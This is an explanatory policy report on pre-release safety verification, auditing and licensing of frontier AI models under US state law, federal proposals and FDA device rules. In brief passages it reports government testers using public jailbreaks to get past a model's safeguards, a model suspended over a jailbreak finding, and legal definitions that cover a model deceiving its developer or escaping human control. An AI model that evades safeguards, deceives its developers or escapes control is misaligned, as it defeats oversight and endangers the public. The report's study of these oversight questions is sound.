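# Must AI Be Proved Safe Before Release? Pre-Deployment Verification and Third-Party Auditing Under Law

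## What does it mean to verify an AI system before release?

Pre-release verification means checking claims about an AI system's safety before outsiders can use the system. The claims may be about the system, for instance that it cannot help an amateur grow a pathogen, or about the company, for instance that its staff ran the tests they promised to run. The developer, a government agency or a private auditor can do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyzes a system or the organization that runs it. For example, an evaluation might measure how well a model writes hacking tools, and verification would then confirm that the developer took that measurement in the way it reported.

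In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the US administration was considering an order to ensure that models with serious security implications reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Several other arrangements fall between a voluntary scheme and a legal requirement to prove safety.

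### From training to release, and after

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations performed in training. That number is a rough proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding ties catastrophic potential to that threshold, and that OpenAI's small o1-mini model of 2024 outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below it. Other texts use other terms, such as the European Union's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these terms are not synonyms.

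The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in overlapping stages. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from text, images or sound. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples and rewards, alternating between training and tests. Engineers then combine the model with software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make a system people can use.

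The first people to use a new model are often the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Whether a law covers this internal use depends on its definitions. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, counts a model as deployed only once a third party can use it, though it separately requires large developers to provide periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

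A system can also change after release. The developer may fine-tune the model (train it further on selected material) or give it new tools. Better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it plan over many steps, can make an unchanged model more capable, as can more computing power at the time of use. Yet, according to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), developers' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, such as a finished post-training run. A new tool may not trigger one. Wider access matters too, because a system that behaved well with fifty vetted partners will be exposed to many more people who try to get around its filters.

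Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. The *GardenBench* (2026) project, which runs a small set of tests on models every day, recorded a slight drop in the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between July 26 and 27, 2026. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. One small drop is weak evidence that the change was the cause, but the episode shows why a test result needs a date and a description of the exact system tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that tests before release are a poor guide to how AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, behave in operation.

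### Six legal arrangements, from lightest to strictest

Suppose a fictional developer, Wrenfield, plans to release a frontier model next Monday. Today its safety team receives the results of a final test. Twenty-four volunteers with no laboratory training each tried to write a plan for growing a dangerous microbe, twelve with the model's help and twelve with only a search engine. Specialists judged five of the first group's plans workable and two of the second group's.

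That looks worrying, but the groups are small. If seven workable plans were distributed at random among 24 people, five or more would be in the model group about 19 percent of the time. Wrenfield's safety framework, its written protocol for managing catastrophic risk, promises extra safeguards before release "if testing shows that the model gives novices substantial help". The test has neither shown nor ruled out substantial help.

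What Wrenfield must do next depends on the arrangement it works under.

| Arrangement | Who shows what, and to whom | When | If the showing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The developer shows the public its protocol and a summary of its risk assessments | By release day | Penalties for silence, false statements or breaking the protocol; the release stands |
| Self-assessment | The developer records, in a file open to the regulator, why the system meets legal requirements | Before release | The developer must fix the system or hold it back; the regulator may learn of a failure only later |
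| Government early access | The developer hands the model to an agency, which runs its own tests | Days or weeks before release | The agency warns the developer, and the developer decides |
| Third-party audit | The developer opens non-public records and systems to an independent auditor, who reports a conclusion | On a schedule or after a major change | An adverse report; delay only if a rule attaches one |
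| Certification | The developer satisfies a qualified body that a product or company meets a standard | Before claiming the certificate | No certificate, and the loss of whatever depends on it |
| Licence | The developer satisfies a government agency that release is acceptably safe | Before release, sometimes before training | Release is unlawful |

The order is approximate. An audit that can hold up a launch is stricter than a certificate that nobody needs.

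Under a law that requires a published framework, Wrenfield can launch on Monday if it follows its own framework and tells the truth. California's SB 53, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is one such law. It requires a large developer to summarize its risk assessments and their results before or at release, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Wrenfield could therefore write that one test was inconclusive and that it judged the risk acceptable, but not that its tests gave no hint that the model could help with weapons. It would have no incident to report, because California's list of reportable incidents covers actual harm and a model's deception of its developer outside a test.

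*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence. Companies choose their practices and disclose their reasons, government checks the claims, and later laws can build on the evidence. The paper argues that the alternatives are to set rules early, which may entrench the wrong policy, or to delay, which leaves the public exposed.

In a **self-assessment**, the law rather than the company chooses the questions. Wrenfield would have to record the result in its file, explain how it interprets the result, and sign a conclusion that the model meets the legal standard. Conscientious staff might refuse to sign based on a trial with twelve people per group and ask for a larger one. But the manager who decides on that request works for the company, which has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest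 and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

The June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Had Wrenfield joined, federal testers would probably already have the model. They might still never learn of the worrying result, because the order's benchmarks concern cyber capabilities and its text covers access to models without mentioning the developer's own test files. A stricter scheme could require Wrenfield to hand those over as well. Access to the model can still help. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release.

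**Third-party audit.** What Wrenfield must do now depends mostly on when the audit takes place. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers three responses when a reviewer finds that a company has broken its framework: delay nothing, delay certain steps until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The paper's most comprehensive package uses the second option and schedules a review every 12 months. An annual review would probably miss Wrenfield's launch week, and the company's only immediate duty would be to keep the records. If each new release triggers an audit, Wrenfield has to show the auditor the result now.

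**Certification.** Wrenfield would have to disclose the result to the certifying body, which could withhold the certificate until it has results from a larger trial. The effect on Wrenfield would depend on what the certificate provides. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an opt-in system in which certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Wrenfield could still launch without a certificate, but it would lack that protection, which it would want in case a customer used its model to grow a microbe. Where a law makes certification a condition of sale, the certificate works much like a licence.

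Under a **licence** requirement, Wrenfield may not launch until an agency approves the model. It would have to submit the result and wait, even if the model is harmless. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers American regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as models. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can alter its product every week after approval.

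A licence can also be required before a model is developed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, and says one reason for wanting both is that thieves may steal a model, or insiders may leak it, before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might one day submit a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, with preapproval as a possible further step. Under that approach, Wrenfield would have made its safety case before training its model.

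*Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, both spoke in favor of licensing before the US Senate. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had instead enacted laws based on transparency and safety frameworks, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### Four distinctions

All six arrangements apply before anyone gets hurt. Liability applies afterwards, through the courts, and influences developers because they expect to pay for harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which approach works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the full harm, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

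For Wrenfield, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. The company understands its model better than any agency does, which favours liability. But SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a single event could cost more than the company can pay. Victims might also struggle to trace an outbreak to a chatbot. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

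A **compliance audit** checks whether the developer followed its framework or a stated rule. An **adequacy assessment** evaluates whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Wrenfield could easily pass a compliance audit because its framework requires safeguards if testing *shows* substantial help, and testing has not shown this. An adequacy assessor would ask whether a trial with twelve people per group could have detected anything smaller than a very large effect.

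The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its proposal for federal law on the difference between checking compliance and judging adequacy. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI proposes that accredited private bodies could eventually check compliance, which it regards as a technical matter, but that the government would always judge adequacy. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI contends that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address frontier risks adequately.

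**Auditing a model and auditing a company.** Testers who examine only Wrenfield's launch version may find that its filters work. They would not learn that the company's researchers have used an unfiltered version since summer, or that thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. They want audits to cover computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think legislation should cover large developers rather than particular models. Auditing a whole company requires more access and more time, and Brundage and colleagues still expect some individual audits to concentrate on one component.

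**Access to a model and power to stop it.** An agency may be able to test a model without having the authority to delay its release. The June 2026 order states that its section on frontier models authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would add a power to block, but the draft is not law. Conversely, an official with the power to halt Wrenfield's launch cannot use it sensibly if nobody has to tell the official about the test.

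### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the matter, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. "Proof" here means persuading a decision-maker to that standard, which is far less than mathematical certainty.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is inconclusive, as Wrenfield's is. If the company must show that its model gives novices no substantial help, five plans against two is not enough, and the launch waits. The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, so the launch goes ahead if the government must prove danger. Under a pure publication duty, neither side has to prove anything about danger, and Wrenfield only has to report honestly.

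A single scheme can place the burden of proof differently for different decisions. ARI would let senior officials halt a release immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and one ambiguous trial would probably not meet that standard. Yet ARI also wants developers' frameworks to contain their own stopping conditions, and it would have work halt until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved, a rule under which the doubt counts against Wrenfield.

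The choice depends largely on which mistake seems worse. If Wrenfield holds back a harmless model, it loses some revenue and its customers go without a useful product for a while. Releasing a dangerous model could kill people, and if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned, it cannot recall them. When the tests are weak, it is hard to tell how likely each mistake is.

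Several real developers faced a version of this problem in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not exclude the possibility that new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. Wrenfield could do the same on Monday under a publication duty, but under a licence it would first have to persuade the agency that the safeguards work.

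## Does American law now require proof of safety before release?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires a frontier developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Three states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Each requires a large developer to write and follow a safety framework and to publish a report when it releases a model, but none lets an official refuse the release.

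New York came closest to a stricter rule. The law its governor signed in December 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but an amendment removed the ban three months later. Federal law does require evidence before sale for one group of AI products, medical devices, but that evidence is usually a comparison with an older product.

### One template in three states

The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". New York and Illinois use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer. The operations total includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic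 research at accredited universities. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that California's law has neither limit.

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines the capabilities that would signal catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from its internal use of its models. The statutes let the company decide how to address each topic, so a developer that sets its danger threshold very high still meets the requirement to describe one. Gluck notes that neither the California nor the New York law explicitly requires specific tests, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply.

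The second document is a transparency report, due "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A young company with little revenue could therefore spend a billion dollars of investors' money on training and release a frontier model without publishing anything about its risks.

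The word "concurrently" also matters because it would let Wrenfield, the fictional developer with the inconclusive weapons test, post its report at the same moment it opens the model to customers. Regulators and outside scientists would have no time to object before release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
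| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework duty January 1, 2028 |
| Company filing needed to operate | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
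| Official can refuse a release | No | No | No |

In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require a framework until January 2028, but it sets no later date for the transparency report, which therefore appears to be due from January 2027. That report must summarize risk assessments made under the framework. Until 2028, large developers that already have a framework for California can presumably use that one. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily. From 2028 it requires a yearly independent audit of compliance, which no other state does.

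### What a state can do about a dangerous release

These laws mainly turn a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports the same limit in Illinois.

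For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company in other ways. But a fine of that size is unlikely to stop a company from launching a product it expects to earn billions.

The company can also change what it has promised. If Wrenfield's test had clearly shown that the model gave novices substantial help, its framework would have required extra safeguards. But Wrenfield could weaken that requirement on Friday and launch on Monday, because California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. An attorney general might argue that the old version, still on the website, had become a misleading statement about compliance. The text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, does not settle which version binds the company in the meantime.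 Wrenfield would still have to explain the change publicly, which may deter it more than the legal risk.

An attorney general who wanted a court to halt a launch would have to find the power in a law other than SB 53 or New York's amended act, such as a general statute on business misconduct. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for monetary penalties, and the injunctions the act mentions protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. New York's amended act also provides only for penalties, although Gluck's chart from January 2026 lists injunctive relief.

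New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file there and has paid its share of the program's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but nothing about whether a model is safe, and neither act lets officials reject it because they distrust the model. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day in both states, so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs.

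Once it had filed, Wrenfield could launch on Monday in New York and Illinois, just as in California.

### The ban New York signed and then repealed

Legislators have twice tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut a model down, and risk assessments and safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have banned releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a new state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and took too little account of where people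 would use them.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's model. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

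Before release, the developer also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek an injunction.

Even this ban did not require proof of safety. No agency had to approve a model before release, and a company could defend its decision afterward. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable, a word the act did not define. That would have been hard in Wrenfield's case, with five workable plans against two. Still, the ban would have forced the company's lawyers to ask whether a careful developer would launch after a trial of 24 people or pay for a larger one first, a question the company's framework would not have settled.

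When Hochul signed the ban, she and the bill's sponsors had already agreed on revisions that would remove it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted at the time that these revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. New York makes such revisions in a separate act called a chapter amendment. Hochul has since signed the amendment, which is the law's final version, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

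The amending bill, S8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the whole original article and replaces it with a new one. In place of the ban, the new article requires a yearly review of the framework, and it contains no equivalent of the ban elsewhere. The state's consolidated code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists the new article's ten sections and gives an effective date of January 1, 2027.

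New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases seems to have been formally in effect for eight days. The original act was to take effect 90 days after signature, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026) gives that date as March 19, 2026. On March 27, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the effective date to 2027.

The amendment weakened the act in other ways too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue threshold. The original act had covered any company that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever its revenue. The amendment also removed the duty to keep repeatable test records.

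Some changes made the law stricter. The new article lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it adds a model's escape from human control to the ways a catastrophe can occur. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, so it could require much fuller disclosure, but it probably could not restore the ban.

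New York's RAISE Act no longer contains the ban that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited as missing from California's law. The paper favored the ban because it offered recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

### Medical devices, where the showing comes first

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an AI product off the market. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease generally counts as a medical device, and most such software needs the agency's authorization before sale. Some low-risk products and some decision aids for doctors are exempt. Because the rules depend on intended use, a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about chest pain is not normally a device if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis.

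Of the three main routes to market, most makers use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal statute. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker may not sell the device by this route unless the FDA is persuaded.

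The De Novo route is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The maker must show that the general rules for devices, plus any special requirements for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorize IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The maker tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The program correctly identified patients with more than mild disease about 87 percent of the time and patients without it about 90 percent of the time.

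Premarket approval is the strictest route and covers the highest-risk devices. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and cannot rely only on a comparison with an older product.

Substantial equivalence is a relative claim, so after a chain of clearances, a new device can differ greatly from the first. In 2018 the FDA authorized Viz.ai's ContaCT, which alerts specialists to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, through De Novo. Later that year it cleared an Aidoc program that flags suspected bleeding in the brain, with ContaCT as the predicate. Blockages and bleeding look different on a scan, but both programs move urgent cases up the queue. Clearance supported the claim that Aidoc's program did this about as well as ContaCT, but it did not show that patients survived more often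 in hospitals that bought the program.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court described the 510(k) process as focused on equivalence, not safety. It contrasted the average of 20 hours the agency spent on a 510(k) review with the 1,200 hours it spent on a premarket approval. The Court's description is somewhat harsh for a modern review, because the pacemaker part in that case dated from 1982 and Congress has since written the comparison of safety and effectiveness into the statute, but the basic logic of the route has not changed.

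By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Well over nine in ten had come through 510(k), a few percent through De Novo, and only a handful through premarket approval. The typical AI device on the American market was therefore cleared because its maker showed that it was substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device.

Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data that hospitals collected earlier. Such studies can measure accuracy, but they cannot show what happens when doctors see the software's alerts during their work. For 93 devices, the summary reported no evaluation at more than one site. This omission is serious because when the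 researchers trained their own models to detect collapsed lungs using X-rays from one hospital, the models did markedly worse at others.

A larger review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It covered 691 devices authorized through 2023 and found data from randomized trials in the summaries of only six. Both reviews relied on public summaries, and makers may have given the agency more than the summaries show. But a hospital deciding what to buy often has only the public summary.

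Recalls give a rough measure of how the products performed after authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that many of the faults could have been found before sale. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, but this is a correlation, and companies differ in how closely they monitor their products and how readily they recall them. Roughly 94 percent of the devices had no recalls.

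Since the end of 2022, a device maker has also been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for changes after authorization, such as retraining on new scans, together with the tests each change must pass. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works because the device has one narrow task, and the tests can measure whether it still performs it.

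A frontier model has no single use, so it is hard to say what a similar rule would compare. The obvious predicate for Wrenfield's model is the last model Wrenfield released. If that older model also helped novices plan to grow dangerous microbes, the new one could be substantially equivalent to it and still be dangerous.

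## Can the federal government test or stop a model before release?

Federal testers can examine a frontier model before release if its developer agrees. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had enacted no law that requires developers to hand over a frontier model or sets out when officials may block the release of a dangerous one. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every user. Proposals for more regular oversight range from compulsory testing with no consequences to a full licensing requirement.

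### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the work as focused on national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews in May 2026, according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

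In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but the institute had no power to delay the release. Anthropic released the model about four weeks before the two bodies published their joint report that November. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and in most cases these got past the built-in safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

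Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a second route, through the security agencies. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. It can also help choose the trusted partners who receive the model after the government has had it for 30 days, and the public may have to wait longer.

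Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot see what score makes a model covered. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they need not publish anything. The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result. It seems mainly intended to give hospitals, banks and local utilities time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model, so an alarming score is mostly a reason to make those repairs faster.

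Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that President Trump planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

### The models that went dark in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Five Democratic senators described what followed in an August 4 letter, which Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let a defined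 set of partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which the senators say was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was due in the same weeks. On June 26 the company released it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested the limited launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress concludes that this step formalized government approval for the public release of frontier models.

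No rule required OpenAI to wait, so "formalized" is too strong a word legally. But OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's models were still under the controls, and it could hardly have ignored what the department might do if it refused. A developer that wants to launch on a fixed date now has good reason to ask the government first.

Export controls are poorly suited to this job. They govern what foreigners receive, so a company able to verify nationality could have obeyed the June directive and kept both models available to Americans, including any American who knew the jailbreak. There was also no published test of how dangerous a model must be for the controls to apply. Liccardo's office reports that a bipartisan group of House members asked the department for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its decision. The senators later asked which officials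 decide, how they tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal.

The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which is on a US trade blacklist, roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is weak evidence, because many things affect a share price. Still, a business that lost access to its model overnight had an obvious reason to find a substitute, which might well be Chinese. As a remedy, the senators proposed a statute with public standards.

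### What the bills would compel

Several such statutes have been proposed, but none of those in the table is law. The proposals differ in what triggers government involvement, what access government testers get, what standard the model must meet, who decides, and where the developer can appeal.

| Proposal | Testing or access before release | Who could stop a model, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|
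| Warner's Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | Compulsory access for NSA testing | Nobody |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (September 2026, no published text) | In dispute | The government, if it judges the model unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | A public report by release day; no government test | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
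| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Assessment by independent organizations | The government, by withholding approval |

The mildest form of compulsion gives the government access to models but no power to block their release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed this in July, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that developers would have to let the NSA test covered models, but could release them without approval and would not have to act on the results. The NSA's director would share guidance to help companies make voluntary fixes. The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities instead of by computing power, which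 avoids the rough proxy of 10^26 operations but leaves more room to argue about which models it covers.

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would also start by having developers of advanced systems submit information to a Department of Energy program before release, as Hawley's office describes in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Fines for noncompliance would start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

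There is a decent case for giving the government access to models without a veto over their release. Officials would at least know what a model can do, and an official who misread a test could not keep a useful product off the market. But if the NSA concluded that a model was dangerous, the developer could still release it unless another department imposed export controls again.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have given a new AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to it on September 29, 2026. He was negotiating a different bill at the time with Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

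That negotiation centered on a duty of care. According to Stan, citing Reuters, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. This is the closest the Senate's leaders have come to asking for proof of safety, and the proof would concern the company's conduct. Wrenfield, whose trial was inconclusive, could not show that its model was harmless, but it could be asked to show that a careful company would have stopped at 24 volunteers. That would be hard to show, because a larger trial costs so little compared with a launch.

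One point of dispute was who runs the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the approach discussed in the Senate talks, the government would block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. If a judge needed two weeks to decide, the Senate's approach would keep a harmless model off the market during that time, while Anthropic's would leave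 a dangerous one on it. Prior court review does protect a company from an official who acts on a rumor or a grudge, which matters more after officials gave their reasons in private in June.

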